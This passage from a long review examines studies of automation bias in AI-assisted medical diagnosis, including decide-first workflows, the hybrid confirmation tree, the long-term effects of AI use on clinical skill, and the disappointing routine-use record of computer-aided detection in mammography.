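- without the time limit: 20 + 0.48 × 20 = 29.6%
- with the time limit: 20 + 0.54 × 20 = 30.8%

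Time pressure adds about one point here, while seeing the AI's estimate adds nearly ten, enough to put the expert over the threshold. Weighting advice about equally with one's own estimate can be rational, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces error. The experts gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was worse than their own, but they did not ignore it.

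Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the limit made these errors more severe, because the estimates were off by 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. But with so few cases and standard deviations of about 20 points, the difference has a standard error of roughly 6 and could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also an artificial form of pressure, since the pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting.

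More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The measure of reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

Experience also helped in Pesapane's study. When wrong recommendations came first, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of them and the most experienced 30.0%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating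 19 times both with and without AI. Each of these groups contained only two or three people, and Dratsch and colleagues had only five very experienced radiologists, so none of the studies is large enough to show how much protection experience gives. Experience did not fully protect radiologists in either mammography study. It may also have a drawback if it leads clinicians to discount all advice, including good advice.

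### Whether planted errors are a fair test

Sánchez objects that wrong suggestions were far more common in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment than in clinical use. This matters a great deal for the total harm. Assume that inexperienced radiologists would be as accurate as they were in the experiment, whatever the AI's error rate. Their overall accuracy would be

- AI wrong in 30% of cases: 0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8% = 61.7%
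- AI wrong in 5% of cases: 0.95 × 79.7% + 0.05 × 19.8% = 76.7%

A radiologist who would be right 70% of the time alone does worse with the first AI and better with the second. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of whether a tool does more harm than good, but better evidence of what happens when the AI makes an error. They may still understate the harm of an error because their AI errs so often. Clinicians who notice several mistakes have more reason to check the next assessment than clinicians whose AI is nearly always right.

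Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. An AI tends to fail on images that are hard for people too, so the radiologist might have been wrong anyway. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they planted errors on cases radiologists were likely to get right. They argue that this weakened the effect, because people are harder to mislead on easy cases. Their argument fits the four cancers, which the radiologists almost never missed unaided, but not the eight healthy X-rays, which they got wrong about half the time.

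Experiments with an AI's own mistakes best answer this objection. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious regions and scores each one out of 100. On the 14 cancers the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. The tool made these errors itself, although the researchers had selected cases so that errors would be common.

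By contrast, on the 14 healthy mammograms that the tool falsely marked, specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. One of these mammograms had marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly recalled this woman unaided, but only two did so with the tool. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance. Or the tool may have made readers less willing to recall anyone, which would explain both the extra missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that the tool also made them search less, since they fixated slightly less often on the mammograms with missed cancers (0.44 times a second with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it).

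Wrong AI output led readers to reverse correct judgements, both when researchers had planted the errors and when they had not. Bernstein's team and Chen's team each had the same readers judge the same cases with and without AI. Pesapane's team recorded radiologists abandoning a correct first impression.

### Confidence displays, warnings and training

One possible remedy is to show clinicians how sure the AI is, so they know when to rely on themselves. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography display that labels the AI's output as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and suggests that radiologists use their own judgement on uncertain cases. Average sensitivity was 95% with this display, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% unaided. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, so some of the gain in sensitivity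 may come from radiologists being more willing to call a case positive. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger reader studies are needed. The display also does not address confident errors, and may make them worse by labelling them reliable.

There is less evidence that warnings about AI's limits help. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference to how radiologists assessed lung nodules with AI. The tutorial had little room to make a difference, because the radiologists changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output. Knowing that advice comes from a machine doesn't seem to help either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an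 AI or to a human expert.

Clinicians with longer training were still misled by wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI (details in Sánchez). They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave unaltered advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

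Lahore University of Management Sciences registered another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which began in January 2026 and is due to enrol 50 physicians. The intervention shows them the model's baseline accuracy as a warning, along with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The researchers will measure whether this reduces uncritical acceptance of wrong recommendations.

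## Experiments that varied whether the clinician decided before seeing the advice

Warnings and training leave it to clinicians to resist wrong advice. A hospital could instead require a provisional judgement, which the clinician records before the advice appears. Four experiments with newer AI compared this order with showing the advice from the start. In one, decisions were more accurate when clinicians decided first. The other three found little difference in overall accuracy, and in one of these, clinicians who had decided first hardly ever changed their answers, so the AI had almost no effect on their decisions. Researchers have also calculated how accurate decisions would be if clinicians never saw the advice and a rule combined their judgement with the AI's. In ten datasets, this did better than showing clinicians the advice, but it takes up a second person's time.

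### Dog X-rays with 33 questions each

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and marked those scoring at least 60% with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start. The other eight answered all 33 questions, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience.

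They counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the X-ray earlier had reported it. They chose many X-rays on which those radiologists had disagreed, to make the task harder and any effect of the AI easier to detect.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who decided first. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.07, against a threshold of 0.1). The flag's effect is clearer near the 60% cut-off, where a finding with a score of 58% has no flag and one with a score of 61% does, although the AI's evidence for them is nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For those who decided first, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to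 40%. They had made nearly all their decisions before seeing any flags, so their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The remaining 13 points of the first group's jump would then be the effect of the flag.

Seeing the AI output early made much less difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings when they saw the output early and 65% when they decided first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating.

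To check whether following the AI was wise, the researchers looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, since the majority view is most reliable for those findings.

| | AI output from the start | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| AI right: share of present findings missed | 11% | 8% |
| AI wrong: accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| AI wrong: share of absent findings reported | 41% | 36% |

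Showing the AI's output early seems to have helped radiologists when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as expected if it made them follow the AI more. But the differences are small given that the groups had only 11 and 8 people. The gap in accuracy was 4 points when the AI was wrong, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, and 2 points when it was right, with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

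If both gaps are real, early output gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so early output is the better choice unless the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. Overall accuracy was 91% with early output and 90% when radiologists decided first.

### Why so few revisions

The eight radiologists who decided first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they revised about 5% of their answers, mostly by adding a finding the AI had flagged.

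These radiologists would have been more accurate if they had changed more of their answers to match the AI's. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and they were 90% accurate, against the AI's 94%. Each finding was a yes-or-no question, so exactly one side was right whenever they disagreed. To produce the 4-point gap in accuracy, the AI must have been right and the radiologists wrong on about 7.5% of findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, judged by the majority view of other radiologists. Because this group revised so little, its results are close to what they would have been without AI.

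Deciding first did not seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual speeds varied so much that the true difference could be more than a minute in either direction. Radiologists who decided first often spent little time on the AI's output, which would explain why the extra step added so little time. They also rated the tool lower, calling it useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% in the other group, and giving it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2.

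Seeing the AI output early may have had another benefit that accuracy does not measure. The researchers asked radiologists when they would want a colleague's opinion. For findings that the radiologist reported and the AI had not flagged, those who saw the output early wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% for those who decided first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. In a clinic, a colleague might then catch some of the errors. However, these rates varied widely between radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion.

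### Experiments in which clinicians did change their minds

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, published in *Management Science*, reached a more favourable conclusion about deciding first. Physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses with no AI advice, with advice shown alongside the clinical information, or with advice shown after an initial diagnosis. Accuracy and calibration were both best when the advice came after the initial diagnosis and worst without advice. Calibration is how well a physician's confidence matches how often the physician is right.

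Physicians who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The researchers attribute this to physicians processing the clinical information more thoroughly and engaging more with the AI's reasons.

The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study saw only a score and a flag for each of 33 findings, with no reasons to engage with. Thinking aloud may matter too, because it is hard to skip over advice while describing one's thoughts about it to a researcher. A physician working silently in a clinic might skip it. Repeating the experiment without thinking aloud would show how much of the benefit remains.

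Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with a version of the language model GPT-4 that they had instructed to work with clinicians. Seventy physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted their answers into the system and decided whether to revise them. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, with comments on each.

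Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. The difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The physicians who went first scored 75% on their initial answers, without AI, so part of their rise to 82% may come from having another look at the case. The AI alone averaged 87%.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This favours early advice more than any result in the veterinary study. But the trial was designed to detect an overall difference of 10 points, and Everett and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

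Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The advice could have been harder to ignore because the system commented on the physicians' own diagnoses, or because the instructions required them to decide whether to keep or change each answer.

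The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the physician did. The system had received the physician's answers along with the case, and it did not always follow its instructions to disregard them. When the AI agreed with a physician, it could therefore have been repeating the physician's own answer. Software could avoid this by analysing the case before it receives the physician's answer and withholding the result until the physician has answered. Image-reading AI that never receives the radiologist's answer doesn't have this problem.

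### A comparison that found the opposite pattern of agreement

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found that clinicians who decided before seeing the AI's advice ended up closer to it than those who did not, the opposite of what we would expect if a first answer made people resist advice. They built PULSE, an AI agent that proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature for evidence and then refines its answer. They tested it on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and metabolic disease. PULSE's leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents working without it.

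Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's output. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 48% to 56% for those who decided first and 45% to 62% for the others. But the final diagnoses of those who decided first correlated much more strongly with PULSE's (0.72 to 0.88) than the others' did (0.29 to 0.75).

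Huang and colleagues suggest that late advice draws physicians towards the AI, while early advice widens the range of diagnoses they consider and leaves them more independent. That is possible, but the two groups were made up of different people, and only the early-advice group included residents. The groups had only five and six people, so differences in how much individuals trusted PULSE could explain the whole pattern.

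Still, recording a first answer need not make people stubborn. Each of the five specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses. This may be because a rare disease is easier to accept once someone has named it, since the physician can then check whether it fits the symptoms and laboratory results. A radiologist told that a faint finding is present can only look at the same X-ray again. PULSE was also far more accurate than these specialists, whereas the veterinary AI was only a few points more accurate than the radiologists.

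### Anchoring on the advice and anchoring on oneself

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial answer. Clinicians may anchor on the advice if they see it first, or on their own decision if they make it first. Fogliato and colleagues cite several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including confirmation bias and reluctance to waste effort already spent. Reopening a finished case also takes effort.

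Which kind of anchoring does more damage depends on who is right when the two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use a model that makes this precise for yes-or-no decisions. Take only the cases in which the clinician's own answer differs from the AI's, and let

- q be the share of these cases in which the AI is right
- h be the share of right advice that the clinician accepts
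- f be the share of wrong advice that the clinician accepts

The clinician's accuracy in these cases is then

q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

A clinician who always follows the AI (h = f = 1) is right in a share q of disagreements, and one who never revises (h = f = 0) is right in a share 1 − q. When q is two-thirds, as in the veterinary study, the clinician who always follows is right in twice as many disagreements as the one who never revises. When the AI is less accurate than the clinician, q is below one half and never revising is more accurate than always following. Experiments with many planted errors lower q, so they favour clinicians who ignore advice.

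Changing the order can help in two ways. It can change how readily clinicians accept all advice, which helps only if it corrects a tendency to accept too little or too much. Or it can widen the gap between h and f, which helps whether the clinician or the AI is usually right. In the *Management Science* experiment, deciding first widened the gap. In the veterinary study, it seems mainly to have lowered both h and f.

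### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

There is good evidence that radiologists also underuse AI advice, though the danger of anchoring on it gets more attention. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while information about the patient's background did. They attribute the lack of benefit to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

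Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it.

- full weight, if the result is independent: odds of 6 to 4, or 60%
- half the proper weight (multiplying the odds by √6 instead of 6): odds of 2.4 to 4, or 38%

But the AI may have reacted to the same shadow that made the radiologist suspicious. Much of its result would then repeat what the radiologist already knew, and perhaps the odds should only double, to 2 to 4, or 33%. A radiologist who ignored this overlap and gave the result full weight would be far too confident. In this example, ignoring the overlap and giving the result half weight are mistakes that largely cancel out. But when the AI has picked up something the radiologist overlooked, its result is mostly new information, and giving it half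 weight wastes part of it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, described what seems to be the same experiment in a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In that experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, and the AI alone had a higher AUC than 78% of them. AI help worked best when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI predictions made performance worse.

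Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when unsure. Showing the output only to unsure clinicians depends on them knowing when they need help, and Kunar's volunteers, who could choose whether to see the marks, did not seem to know.

### Combining two judgements without showing either

If people neither accept enough right advice nor reject enough wrong advice, one solution is to stop asking them to judge advice. Berger and colleagues propose a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

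1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI help, and that answer is final.

This resembles double reading with arbitration in breast screening, with the AI as one of the two readers, except that the second person in the tree judges the case from scratch.

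Berger and colleagues simulated the use of the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. The tasks included skin cancer diagnosis, finding lesions during colonoscopy, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of unaided people. They compared this with the answers people gave after seeing the AI's advice.

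The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

Almost all of the difference arises in disagreements. Of every 100 cases, an unaided person and the AI disagreed on about 34. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People who saw advice that contradicted them accepted it in 34% of cases when it was right and rejected it in 80% when it was wrong. In the tree, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases in which it was right and against it in 47% of those in which it was wrong. The number of disagreements resolved correctly is therefore roughly

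- with advice: 21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80 = 17.5
- with the tree: 21 × 0.71 + 13 × 0.47 = 21.0
- always siding with the AI: 21

The tree therefore gets about 3.5 more cases in 100 right than people with advice do, but on these averages it is no more accurate than the AI alone. On tasks where people with advice beat the AI, the tree beat it by more, and on tasks where they fell short of the AI, the tree narrowed the gap. An institution that wants a person involved in every decision would lose little accuracy by using the tree instead of the AI alone, and could gain some where people know things the AI does not.

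If people's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, the tree would do better still. With accuracy p for each person and a for the AI, it would be right with probability

p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two, the final answer is right only if the second person is also right. The AIs were right in 77% of cases, and the figures above imply that unaided people were right in about 69%. If their errors were independent, the final answer would be right in 81% of cases. The actual figure is closer to 77%, because people and AIs tend to get the same cases wrong. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right less than half the time.

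### What the tree costs

When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. If those gaps stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the tree would lose its advantage over people with advice once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

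By the same averages, the first person and the AI were also both wrong in about 10 of every 100 cases, and the tree accepts their shared answer without review by the second person.

The second person is needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so the comparison is partly between one person with advice and, on average, about one and a third people without it. Some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping judgements independent. A fairer test would also give the people with advice a second opinion whenever they disagreed with the AI.

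The second person's skill makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues took five datasets in which the same people judged cases with and without advice, and divided those people into three groups by skill. With a highly skilled second person, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest group and 5.6 points for the strongest. With a weak second person, it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. A hospital could let junior doctors read first and keep its best readers for the disagreements.

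Explanations did little to close the gap. Four of the datasets included conditions in which the AI also explained its answers, 16 in all. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of these, about equally accurate in 2 and less accurate in 3. Those 3 all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right only 51% of the time, so the second person's answer was close to a random guess. The expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice, while the tree was 3 points more accurate.

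These results all concern yes-or-no decisions and count every error equally. In breast screening, a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, so a programme would need to know how the rule affects each kind of error. The tree found more true positives than advice did in all ten datasets, but was better at clearing true negatives in only half of them.

### Effects that appear only with repeated use

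People may learn over time when to trust an AI, or they may stop checking it. The experiments on timing were too short to show which. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays in two sessions, and Everett and colleagues' physicians had one hour. Even so, the veterinary radiologists' opinions of the AI changed during the study. The two groups differed by less than 10 points in how often they found the AI useful on the first five X-rays, and by as much as 30 points on the last five.

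*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. It defines four effects that a trial could measure. In a hypothetical example, clinicians are right in 70% of cases if they have never used the AI and 78% the first time they use it. After a year of constant use, they are right in 74% of cases with the AI and 66% without it.

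- The immediate effect is what the AI adds on first use: 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect is how the year of use changes aided performance: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
- The global effect is aided performance after the year compared with never having the AI: 74 − 70 = +4 points.
- The skilling effect is how the year of use changes unaided performance: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

A one-day experiment would find the gain of 8 points but miss the later loss of skill. Comparing aided and unaided cases read by the same experienced users would also mislead. It would give 74 − 66 = 8 points, because it would count making up for a loss of skill that the AI had caused as a benefit of the AI.

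To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered times and others stop at staggered times. They show that the common alternative of switching the AI on and off at random from case to case gives biased results if earlier use changes later behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that radiologists' behaviour does change as they use AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and by the second year they rejected 12%. The fall in rejections alone doesn't show whether they learned that the AI was usually right or began to check it less carefully.

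Deciding before seeing the AI's output could matter more over a year of use than in a short experiment. It makes clinicians practise reading without help on every case, which might preserve their skill. But they might also come to treat the first answer as a formality and enter it quickly because the AI's output is one click away. A trial could test this by assigning clinicians to decide either before or after seeing the output for months, and occasionally withholding it to see how well they read without it.

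## What happened when assisted reading entered routine practice

American breast clinics have read mammograms with CAD for far longer than any experiment on timing has lasted. Three large studies compared clinic results with and without CAD, and none found that radiologists caught more invasive cancers with its help. Good evidence shows that radiologists dismiss many correct marks. They may also have looked at the marks too early, but none of the three studies recorded when radiologists opened them. A newer study of AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs had timing records, which show that the AI's alerts nearly always came too late to do part of their intended job.

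### From approval to routine use

The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) product for mammograms in 1998, based on studies with test sets, for use after an unaided reading. In 2001, radiologists still used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

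Payment was probably not the only reason CAD spread. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports an editorial by the statistician Donald Berry that mentions three others, none of which depends on CAD finding more cancers. Berry points out that manufacturers built CAD into the digital mammography equipment clinics were buying anyway. He adds that radiologists find the marks comforting, and that the marks, or their absence, may help a radiologist who is sued for malpractice.

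Lehman and colleagues estimated American spending on CAD at more than $400 million a year. Clinics kept using it after the first discouraging results, according to a survey of 400 randomly chosen facilities reported in HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017).

### Two early studies that disagreed

Freer and Ulissey (2001) studied 12,860 women at a community breast centre. For each mammogram, the radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then immediately looked at the CAD marks and recorded another. Lehman and colleagues cite this study among the sources for the most optimistic view of CAD, that it raises sensitivity by about 20%. Gur and colleagues (2004) instead compared cancer detection and recall rates before and after a CAD system came into use, and neither changed much.

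Both results could be right, because the two designs measure different things. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and a radiologist who has no CAD finds 80 of them. With CAD installed, the radiologist searches a little less carefully, knowing that marks will follow:

- cancers found on the first look: 72
- cancers added after seeing the marks: 8
- gain in a study like Freer and Ulissey's: 8 ÷ 72, or 11%
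- gain in a study like Gur and colleagues': 80 − 80 = 0

Gur and colleagues' design captures the effect of a weaker first look, but also the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients.

### Clinics before and after they installed CAD

AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007) describes the first large study, by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. They examined the records of about 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. At the seven facilities that installed CAD during those years, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

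Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance, as only 156 of the women whose mammograms were read with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that if the rise was real, CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer. The raw figures give the same answer for recalls:

- extra recalls per 1,000 mammograms: 132 − 101 = 31
- extra cancers per 1,000, at 5.5 cancers per 1,000: 5.5 × 0.036 = 0.198
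- extra recalls for each extra cancer: 31 ÷ 0.198, or about 157

The seven facilities started with a lower recall rate than the 36 that never installed CAD (10.1% versus 11.2%), so some of the increase might have been a drift back towards the average. But that would not explain why they ended well above the others.

Fenton's second study was much larger, covering 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. NEJM Clinician reports that at the 25 facilities that installed CAD, recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9% and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%. The large rise in false alarms seen in the first study did not recur, but CAD showed no benefit either. The facilities found fewer cancers after installing CAD (3.2 per 1,000, compared with 3.6 before), though differences between the women screened in the two periods seem to account for this. After adjusting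 for age, breast density and other factors, Fenton's team found almost identical odds of detection with and without CAD (odds ratio 1.01), according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011).

Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, objects to judging CAD by how many cancers clinics find. In AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), he argues that users can at best hope to find cancers at an earlier stage. This is a good point, because if CAD reveals a cancer this year that a radiologist would otherwise have found next year, it adds one to this year's count and takes one from next year's. Once a clinic has used CAD for several years, the two effects cancel and the detection rate is about the same as before.

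But Fenton's second study found no evidence that CAD led to earlier detection. The odds that an invasive cancer was stage I were 0.97 times as high with CAD as without it, and the odds that the cancer measured 15 mm or less were 0.92 times as high. Neither difference was statistically significant. The facilities had used CAD for an average of only 28 months, so many women were having their first or second mammogram with it, and a temporary rise in detection should still have been visible.

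### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Digital mammography was already replacing film when Fenton's second study appeared, and some of the radiologists in that study were new to CAD. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

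The table compares the three studies. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Some cases become invasive cancer and others never cause harm.

| | Fenton's first study, 7 facilities (before → after CAD) | Fenton's second study, 25 facilities (before → after CAD) | Lehman and colleagues (without → with CAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1% → 13.2% | 8.4% → 8.9% | 9.1% → 8.7% |
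| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.9% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 → 2.63 | 2.8 → 2.3 | 3.05 → 2.91 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.17 → 1.57 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.95 → 1.19 |

Clinics found slightly more DCIS with CAD in all three studies, but the difference was statistically significant only in Lehman and colleagues' study. CAD is very good at marking calcifications, a common sign of DCIS, so the marks seem to have changed what radiologists reported. It is doubtful that women gained from this, because treating DCIS that would never have become invasive only harms them.

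Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.53 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This looks like the most worrying result in the record, because it compares radiologists with themselves.

The finding that the 107 radiologists missed a larger share of cancers with CAD than without it rests on few cases. They read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At about 4.9 cancers per 1,000, the rate for all the mammograms read without CAD, about 226 of those women had cancer, and the radiologists missed about 24 of them. At the miss rate they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38, a difference of roughly 14 women. The radiologists used CAD at some sites and worked without it at others, so the study compares the same radiologists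 but not the same clinics or patients. Lehman and colleagues themselves advise caution about the finding.

### Why the benefit did not appear

False marks explain the extra recalls better than they explain the lack of extra cancers. Even on the optimistic view of CAD, Lehman and colleagues count 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found, in line with the earlier estimate of about 2,200. CAD's effect on recalls shrank across the three studies, from 3.1 percentage points to 0.5 and then to none. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the marks, though the third study also involved digital images and probably newer software.

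There is strong evidence that a radiologist who gets used to dismissing marks will dismiss some correct ones too. Yee (2014), in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, describes a reader study by Elodia Cole and colleagues. The cases came from DMIST, a large American trial of digital mammography that had not used CAD. Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases with one company's CAD, and another 15 read a different 300 with a competitor's. Half of the women in each set had cancer. The radiologists judged each case first without the CAD marks and then with them.

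| | Sensitivity, alone → with CAD | Specificity, alone → with CAD | AUC, alone → with CAD | Software's own sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCAD (14 readers) | 49% → 51% | 89% → 87% | 0.71 → 0.72 | 75% |
| R2 (15 readers) | 51% → 53% | 87% → 86% | 0.71 → 0.72 | 73% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and the radiologists kept their original rating in about 98% of cases. The iCAD software detected 75% of the cancers, while the radiologists alone recalled 49%, so the software must have detected cancers they did not recall, amounting to at least 26% of the total. Seeing the software's marks raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 2 points, so it led them to recall at most about one in 13 of those missed cancers.

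Another reader study, *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012), used cancers that radiologists had missed at screening. According to a summary of the paper, CAD reduced diagnostic errors, but the readers ignored more than two-thirds of its prompts. Practice may not fix this quickly. In one experiment, readers who received individual feedback after each batch of cases became no better at telling correct marks from false ones.

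The radiologists in Cole and colleagues' study read in the order on the label and gained almost nothing from CAD. Following the label in clinics would therefore probably not have restored CAD's benefit, although it might have prevented some harm from misplaced marks, as it did for Kunar's students. Radiologists in clinics may well have opened the marks too early, because displaying them at once saves time on a long worklist, and the clinic's statistics would not reveal it. Fenton suggested something similar in 2011, when he told AuntMinnie that doctors might not be using CAD effectively in daily practice, where they follow the intended procedure less strictly than in a study.

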